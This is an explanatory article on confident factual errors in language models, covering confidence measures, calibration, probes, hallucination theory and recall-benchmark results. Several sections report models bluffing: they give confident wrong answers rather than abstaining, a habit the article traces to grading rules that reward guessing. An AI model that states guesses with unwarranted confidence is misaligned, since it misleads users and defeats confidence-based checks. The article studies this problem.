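# High-confidence factual errors in closed and open language models

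## What it means for a false statement to carry high confidence

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. They answer many factual questions correctly but also produce fluent, plausible statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Some hallucinations misreport a document the user supplied. Others are factual errors that a model makes from memory, and those are the concern here.

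A confident error is a false answer whose confidence, on a named measure, exceeds a stated threshold. Such errors are more dangerous than hesitant ones because they give readers no cue to check, and because software that screens answers by confidence lets them through. Researchers define hallucination inconsistently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) first defines hallucinations as untrue answers that a model gives confidently, then a few lines later simply as plausible falsehoods. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% included confidence or plausibility in their definition. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one said the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work did so.

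More can be measured in an open model than in a closed one. Anyone can download and run an open model's weights (the numbers set during training), so they can read its full probabilities and internal activity. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, which hides the weights and internal activity.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. The prompt began with a short preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, then asked what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The model answered hydrogen gas. The right answer is hydrogen chloride, which the same model had given when the question came without the preamble. There are several ways to measure how confident the model was in "hydrogen gas", and they can give different results for the same answer.

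### Ways to measure confidence

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. The token probability of an answer is the probability the model gave to the tokens in that answer. Simhi and colleagues measured 0.98 for "hydrogen gas", using only the first token of the answer itself. They also used the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, which must be at least 0.96 here because the second token's probability can be at most 0.02.

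Services that reveal these numbers usually return their logarithms. The log-probability of a certain token is 0, that of a token at 0.98 is about −0.02, and that of a token at 0.5 is about −0.69. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens)

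If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their log-probabilities are −0.105 and −0.223, which sum to −0.329, so the whole answer has probability 0.72. A long answer scores low on this measure merely because it is long. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the log-probabilities before converting back to a probability, which gives 0.85 for the two-token answer.

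Entropy describes the whole set of candidates for the next token, while token probability describes only the one the software picked. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the candidates. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. If the model gives "raise" 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. If one word had 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, it would be about 0.39. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability.

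All of these numbers describe predictions about which words come next. They indicate truth only to the extent that true continuations tend to be the probable ones, and they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions and recomputed the length-adjusted token probability of each answer with different text in front of it. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The bare-question score was below the models' actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the score with the original prompt was above it in all 20. A reported token probability for an answer is therefore incomplete unless the prompt is also given.

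Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. Kim and Kang used a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct; a model that replies "hydrogen gas, 0.95" has a stated confidence of 95%. A model may also express doubt in words such as "probably". Tao and colleagues had a second language model convert such hedges into a score. Kim, Gal and colleagues used a coarser rule, which counts any answer without an explicit expression of doubt as confident. That rule captures how an answer sounds to a reader, but it counts most short factual answers as confident because they contain no hedge.

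Measuring consistency requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, the consistency of that answer is 0.8. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a bare date with no sign of doubt, so a user who asked only once would not have seen that each answer's consistency was one in three.

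Counting identical answers treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Semantic entropy corrects this by grouping the samples by meaning before computing the entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings, with an entropy of 1.10 if each turns up equally often, but they form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. If four samples out of five say that a bank's profit rose and one says that it fell, the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the semantic entropy is about 0.50. The grouping can be wrong, as in a case Farquhar and colleagues report where some samples gave a full date and others only the year, and the method treated this as disagreement.

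The semantic entropy for "hydrogen gas" was zero to within rounding, so token probability and repeated sampling agreed, but the two measures sometimes disagree. When Simhi and colleagues asked another version of Llama who wrote the song "The Climb", it named Miley Cyrus, who only sang it. The token probability was 0.42, yet the semantic entropy was again practically zero. This can happen when the probability is split among several ways of starting the same answer. A threshold of 0.9 on token probability would therefore miss this confident error, even though its semantic entropy is almost as low as possible.

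### Calibration and ranking

A single answer is right or wrong, so nobody can say from one case whether 90% was the proper confidence for it. Over many answers one can. A measure of confidence is calibrated if, among all answers held at a given level, the share of right ones equals that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked mostly on image classifiers, write the condition as

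P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Real data never contain enough answers at exactly 0.9 to test this. The usual substitute is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

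Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence, and gets three right in each group. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 in the 90% bin and |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

ECE does not show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, because the formula takes absolute values. It also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. For example, a model might give half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 30%, and get 60% of each half right. Its ECE is 0.3 if each half has its own bin, but 0 if all the answers share one bin, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

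ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence helps to pick out the wrong answers, which is what a filter needs. Researchers measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example of ten answers has six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong one has it in 6, and 12 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the model's two confidence levels don't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

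A model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to its six right answers and 95% to its four wrong ones. Every wrong answer ranks below every right one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.4% and the accuracy is 60%, so with all ten answers in one bin the ECE is 0.374. Anyone with an answer key for some similar questions could still separate the right answers from the wrong ones by moving the threshold to 97%. No threshold can do this for a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right, even though its ECE is 0, because its AUROC is 0.5.

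Measurements on real models also show that calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones can differ. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events with a second estimate read from its internal activity. The two ranked right and wrong forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the internal estimate. But the internal estimate was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. These figures are for forecasts and do not carry over to recalled facts. Tao and colleagues tested 80 open and closed models on multiple-choice questions and likewise found that a well-calibrated model may not be good at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

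### How many confident errors to expect

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of 1,000 answers given with 95% confidence, 50 will be wrong on average, and of 1,000 given with 99% confidence, 10 will be. The expected number of errors above any confidence threshold is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the answers above it. A collection of confident errors is therefore weak evidence about a model that answers millions of questions a day. The important facts are how far the number of confident errors exceeds this baseline and which questions they occur on.

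The excess is easy to compute once someone has graded the answers. In Sarfati and colleagues' data, forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. A calibrated model would make about 70 errors per 1,000 such forecasts, but the actual rate implies 300, an excess of 230. With 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, a calibrated model would make about 50 errors, and chance alone moves that count by about 7 in either direction, so 60 errors would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

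ECE also may not show where the errors fall. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers given at 95% confidence are about drug doses, and all 50 errors are among those 100. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its 95% confidence answers about drug doses are right only half the time. Calibration is measured over a group of questions, so a model can score well on a mixed benchmark and badly on any small topic within it.

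### Hidden states, probes and the stages of training

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers before assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The model computes the final probabilities from the hidden state at the last layer, but hidden states can carry much information that doesn't appear in the output.

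A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's hidden states. To build one for factual errors, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The logistic function converts this score to a probability of error between 0 and 1; a score of 1.4, for instance, becomes 0.80. Training the probe does not change the model. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, a fair test uses questions it has not seen, preferably of a different kind.

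A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it writes its answer or states its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that stated confidence is poor because the process that generates text fails to use an internal signal of accuracy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to an internal representation that forms while the model is still answering, before any request for a rating, and that contains more information than the token log-probabilities. The two findings are compatible because stated confidence can have a real internal origin and still be a bad guide to accuracy. Together, they are a reason to distinguish how sure an answer sounds, how much probability the model gives it, and whether the hidden states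 indicate that it is doubtful.

A model's confidence can also depend on its stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict a vast body of text, so it may continue a question with an answer or with five more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, usually using human judgements about which replies are better. Nearly all the models that the public uses have been tuned this way. Tuning can change the token probabilities as well as the tone, so results about the confidence of base models need to be tested again on tuned ones.

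### What an outsider can measure

| Signal | Closed model, text only | Closed model that returns some log-probabilities | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words in the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes, by repeated sampling | Yes, by repeated sampling | Yes, by repeated sampling |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, from counts of answers | Yes, from counts or probabilities | Yes, from counts or probabilities |
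| Token probability of the model's own answer | Rough estimate by sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy over all possible next tokens | Rough estimate by sampling | Approximation from the few most probable tokens | Yes |
| Token probability of an answer the outsider supplies | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Hidden states, and probes trained on them | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden states of a separate reader model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

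The entries in the middle column change with company policies. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4, OpenAI's service did not return probabilities, so they devised the version of semantic entropy that needs only counts of answers. Sampling ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as sampling one. Computing ECE and AUROC requires no special access, but it does require knowing the right answers.

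The last row, the reader model, is a workaround. A reader model is an open model that processes another model's finished text, so that a researcher can use the reader's hidden states to judge that text. Pesaranghader and Li warn about a simpler version that uses the second model's token probabilities. These probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different facts.

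### Three sources of a confident error

Errors that look alike on the page can arise in different ways, and the measures above respond differently to each.

If a model's training text repeats a common misconception, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model can learn it just as it learns facts. It should then give the false answer in every sample and under every wording of the question, with high token probability and high stated confidence. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these cases from the start, because semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If training gave the falsehood the same standing as a truth, it is not obvious that any signal inside the model could reveal the error.

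In the hydrochloric acid example, by contrast, the prompt overrode a fact the model could otherwise produce. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had already distinguished errors caused by missing knowledge from errors made despite knowledge. The 2025 experiments by Simhi and colleagues apply that distinction with a strict test. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it gives exactly the right answer six times, once when it always picks the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The experimenters add the preamble only after the model passes this test, then check whether the answer changes. The wrong answer may be both probable and consistent under the altered prompt, in which case resampling that prompt won't reveal the error, though rewording the question might.

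In the birthday example, the model does not know the date, so it guesses one and gives no hint of doubt. Kalai and colleagues, who also offer a statistical account of why training produces such errors, compare them to the bluffs of students in written exams, who write "September 30" when they could defend only "sometime in autumn". A bluff of this kind sounds confident and may carry a high stated confidence, but its token probability and consistency tend to be low, so whether it counts as a confident error depends on the measure.

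Kim, Gal and colleagues tried to sort errors by behaviour alone. They put trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and repeated each question with different wordings, instructions and randomness settings. Some variant produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models first got wrong. For another 36%, no variant produced the right answer or any expression of doubt, and for the remaining 2%, the model expressed doubt at some point. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know" as a reply, the 36% share fell to 4% and the share with expressed doubt rose to 32%. Most of the errors that had persisted across variants therefore look more like firm guesses than false beliefs.

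The percentages make the sorting look more precise than it is. A question left the stubborn group if the model expressed doubt under even one variant, and a fact counted as accessible if the model answered correctly even once. For the median question in the accessible group, only 17% of the rewordings succeeded with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, which the six-answer test of Simhi and colleagues would mostly exclude. Papers also differ in how they use "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, while Kim, Gal and colleagues use it for wrong answers that no rewording corrects.

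## What statistical theory predicts about confident errors

The three invented birthdays come from theoretical work on why language models make factual errors. Kalai and Vempala gave the original argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a model that generates text without a prompt. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. Both versions give a minimum error rate, but they don't imply that models will make these errors with high confidence.

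### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence reporting that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A reader could not work out from any amount of other text whether it is true, whereas anyone who knows arithmetic can check that 17 is less than 252,395. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must treat them as likely. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the model makes up such a sentence, it will almost certainly be false.

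Suppose half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model reproduces that proportion, so about half of the lunches it describes will also be new. It cannot distinguish the new lunches that really happened from those that didn't, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the new lunches it describes are therefore false, so its error rate is close to 50%.

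Nobody can count posts that are missing, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates their share. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples. If 1,000 posts include 500 facts that appear once, the chance that the next post reports something new is about 50%. Kalai and Vempala call this ratio the monofact rate. In the simplest form of their result, the following holds with at least 99% probability for a model trained on n documents:

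error rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the data are plentiful and falsehoods far outnumber facts. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies of statements in real text, averaged over statements to which the model assigns about the same probability. In general, the minimum error rate cannot be much higher than this bound. Kalai and Vempala show this with a crude calibrated program that outputs memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. Its error rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

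The theory also implies that calibration does not require a model to invent references. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so few titles are monofacts. Models were still notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store much more than titles.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films at a time, and controlled how often each fact was repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the bound allows an error rate below the monofact rate. When they gave extra weight to as little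 as 5% of the training examples, the models became overconfident about those facts and errors fell by up to 40%. Greater miscalibration can therefore accompany fewer errors if the extra confidence is in facts the model has learned correctly. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so the test may not have had independent referees.

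### From generating statements to classifying them

The 2025 version starts from a different problem. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half of errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to tell them apart. Any language model can attempt it: look up the probability the model gives to a statement, and accept the statement as valid if that probability is above a threshold. The theorem relates the model's errors on this test to its errors when it writes:

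err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixed test that the classifier gets wrong, with the threshold set at 1/|E|.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| the number of plausible errors.
- δ is the calibration term, |p̂(A) − p(A)|. A is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to that set, and p(A) is the share of real text that falls in it.

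The proof starts from 2 × err_iiv. Because the test is an even mix of errors and valid text, this equals the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the total probability that the model assigns to them. The share of valid text rejected is 1 − p(A), which is within δ of the probability that the model assigns outside A. That probability is divided between errors and valid statements, and the valid statements get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total. Adding these bounds gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem rearranged.

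When the model answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses for any single prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong responses for any single prompt. "I don't know" counts as a valid response.

### The birthday example in numbers

Take people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training data, and a model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, which makes err_iiv 0.5. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. No date is in A, so δ is 0. The minimum error rate is

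2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995

and the actual rate is 364/365, or 0.997. This model is wrong almost every time it names a date, yet it never gives any date more than 0.3%. A filter on token probability would catch every one of its errors.

Suppose a second model has just as little information about the birthdays but puts 90% on one randomly chosen date for each person. Its error rate is still 0.997. But p̂(A) is now 0.9 while p(A) is about 0.003, so δ is about 0.90 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 0.10. The theorem gives its strongest guarantee for the less confident model and hardly any for the confident one. It explains why a model makes errors about unrecorded birthdays, but not why it assigns a token probability of 0.9 to a wrong date.

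Real models have learned some birthdays but not others. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues adapt the monofact rate to prompts and call it the singleton rate. This is the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples. If ten examples mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the rate is 2/10. A model could memorise those two people's birthdays, so its errors need not be about them. The singletons are only used to estimate how many more people would appear in a larger sample.

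For facts assigned at random, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, δ = 0 and N = 100 million, the minimum is about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the third term is still large. In the other direction, they show that an efficient calibrated program can keep its error rate to about 20%.

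### How weak the calibration condition is

The theorem matters in practice only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂ over the training text. Suppose someone multiplied the probabilities of all statements in A by a common factor, then rescaled all probabilities to sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ were not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training should already have made it. This is a reason to expect small δ in base models, provided they are flexible enough to make the adjustment.

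But a small δ is a much weaker property than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. Suppose a model is asked for 100 people's birthdays. For 50 of them, it assigns 10% probability to the right date. For the other 50, it assigns 90% to a wrong date. In both cases it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other dates. Half of the true dates are in A, so p(A) is 0.5. The model assigns A a probability of 0.1 on the first 50 questions and 0.9 on the rest, so p̂(A) is also 0.5 and δ is 0. Yet the expected calibration error, computed on the model's top answers, is 0.9. A base model could therefore satisfy the theorem's condition and still make many confident errors.

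### Where high confidence could come from

Common misconceptions in the training text, like the one about the Great Wall of China, are the simplest source of confident errors. A model that has learned one can be confidently wrong about the world even if it is calibrated to the text. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss it only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and note that later training removes some common misconceptions.

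A model can also be too limited to represent a pattern in its data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, but it would also be unsure, giving each ending 50%. If nine in ten such sentences were about men, it would give "his mind" 90% in both cases. That probability would be correct on average across all the sentences but far too high for those about women.

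Modern models have subtler limits of this sort. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. It receives the word in chunks rather than letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step answered correctly.

Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited memory could make a model confident in false claims even if its data were perfect. They treat a model as a store for a list of facts that receives a claim and returns a score for how likely the claim is to be on the list. Every claim not on the list counts as false, so the model never has to guess about things it has not seen. They prove that, when facts are rare among plausible claims and the usual logarithmic loss measures error, a model makes the best use of limited memory by giving high confidence to every fact, zero to most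 false claims, and the same high confidence as a fact to the remaining false claims. Forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them would use the memory less well.

Rejecting false claims takes memory, so theory predicts that a model with limited memory will accept some of them with high confidence. A store that accepts every true claim and a share ε of the false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Limiting false acceptances to 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and reducing them to 0.1% takes about 10. At 1%, between three and four of the 364 wrong birthdays for each person would, on average, get the same score as the true one. Guo and Li saw the predicted tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented identity numbers and real ISBNs. However, they scored finished claims, which is closer to asking a model "is this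 true?" than to measuring the token probability of an answer it writes itself.

The remaining source of confident errors is training after the first stage. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess.

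Kalai and colleagues apply this argument to the choice of answer, but the same arithmetic applies to token probabilities. Suppose the best available guess has a 30% chance of being right and the other dates share the remaining 70%. A model that picks dates in proportion to those chances scores about 0.09 on average, while one that always gives the best guess scores 0.3. Training that rewards a higher score therefore pushes the probability the model gives that guess towards 1, while the guess's chance of being right stays at 30%. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. They show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the grading rule was the cause.

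### A score that makes guessing costly

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)k

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a chosen confidence t the break-even point, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

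For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would put the break-even confidence at two thirds. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of about −2.99.

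Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. Under ordinary grading, the model that guessed leads 70 to 60. With a 3-point penalty per wrong answer, its 30 errors reduce its score to 70 − 90 = −20, while the model that abstained still has 60.

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other benchmarks. They also want the instructions to state the threshold t, so that one model can adapt to any threshold. An auditor could then vary t and check whether the model abstains more often when t is higher.

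The rule governs only whether the model answers. When the chance of being right is above t, the model scores best by giving its best guess every time, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right could have a token probability near 1. The rule also doesn't prevent errors when the model assigns 95% probability to a false answer, because answering is the right choice by the model's own estimate.

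### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the world does not change, and that all unseen statements are roughly equally likely to be true. They concede that real facts overlap and often have a mild pattern, and that text with several facts per document might push the minimum error rate below their bound. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, take the opposite view, that more realistic settings would preserve or strengthen the conclusions. Neither position has been proved. Das and Srivastava also point out that the original framework defines truth only by the source of the text, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

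Das and Srivastava's main objection concerns the role of calibration. They prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. Under the original assumptions, errors depend on "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The training data are all true, so a model that never innovates never errs, but one that does innovate errs with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data would not remove the errors as long as the model kept producing new statements.

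Guo and Li raise a different objection. The calibration assumption requires a model to assign probability to facts it has never seen, but they find confident errors even in a setting without that requirement. If they are right, a model that learned to say "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person could still accept some false claims with full confidence.

Kalai and colleagues deny that their theorem makes hallucination inevitable, though other writers have concluded that it is. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but its δ would be large. In a December 2025 talk on this work, Vempala said that later training could in principle bring the error rate to zero. Access to a search engine does not eliminate errors, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds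 nothing.

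## How often closed models answer wrongly and how sure they say they are

The simplest way to study a closed model is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, gets wrong and declines. These counts show how often the model makes factual errors, but not how confident it is in them.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience is a test of recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The model has no search engine and is instructed to give only the answer. It is also told that admitting ignorance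 is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis reports three figures from these grades:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions don't include the size of this penalty, so a model has to infer how cautious to be.

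These figures can be far apart, as they are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition launched in October 2026, the model has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrongly, and the remaining 10% were partial answers and abstentions. Dividing 22 by the 32% that it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 70%. Of every 90 questions the model answered fully, it got 68 right, but the hallucination rate leaves out those correct answers and so is much higher than the share of its answers that were false.

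Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Its net score is outside the top three, the lowest of which is 46. Combined with its hallucination rate, this puts its accuracy below 50%. It therefore keeps its errors low by declining or only partially answering about half of the questions or more. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but makes about a fifth as many errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the net score with the hallucination rate.

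Results were much worse a year earlier. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. Only three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By spring 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so a direct comparison with 2025 understates the improvement. Some figures in the table below are calculated from the published ones, and all are rounded.

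| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

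Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to the same share of questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable's is 69%. The rates differ because Haiku could not answer far more of the questions and declined most of those. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it does not know the answer, so it is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see.

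Models' knowledge has improved faster than their ability to abstain. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, as much as the share answered correctly, so the net score did not change. According to Anthropic, another Claude model, Mythos 5.1, similarly abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

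### Why answering is not a measure of confidence

A test that only counts wrong answers treats an error made with 1% confidence the same as one made with 99% confidence. A model that rarely abstains may still assign low probabilities to its answers, perhaps answering anyway because its training rewarded guessing.

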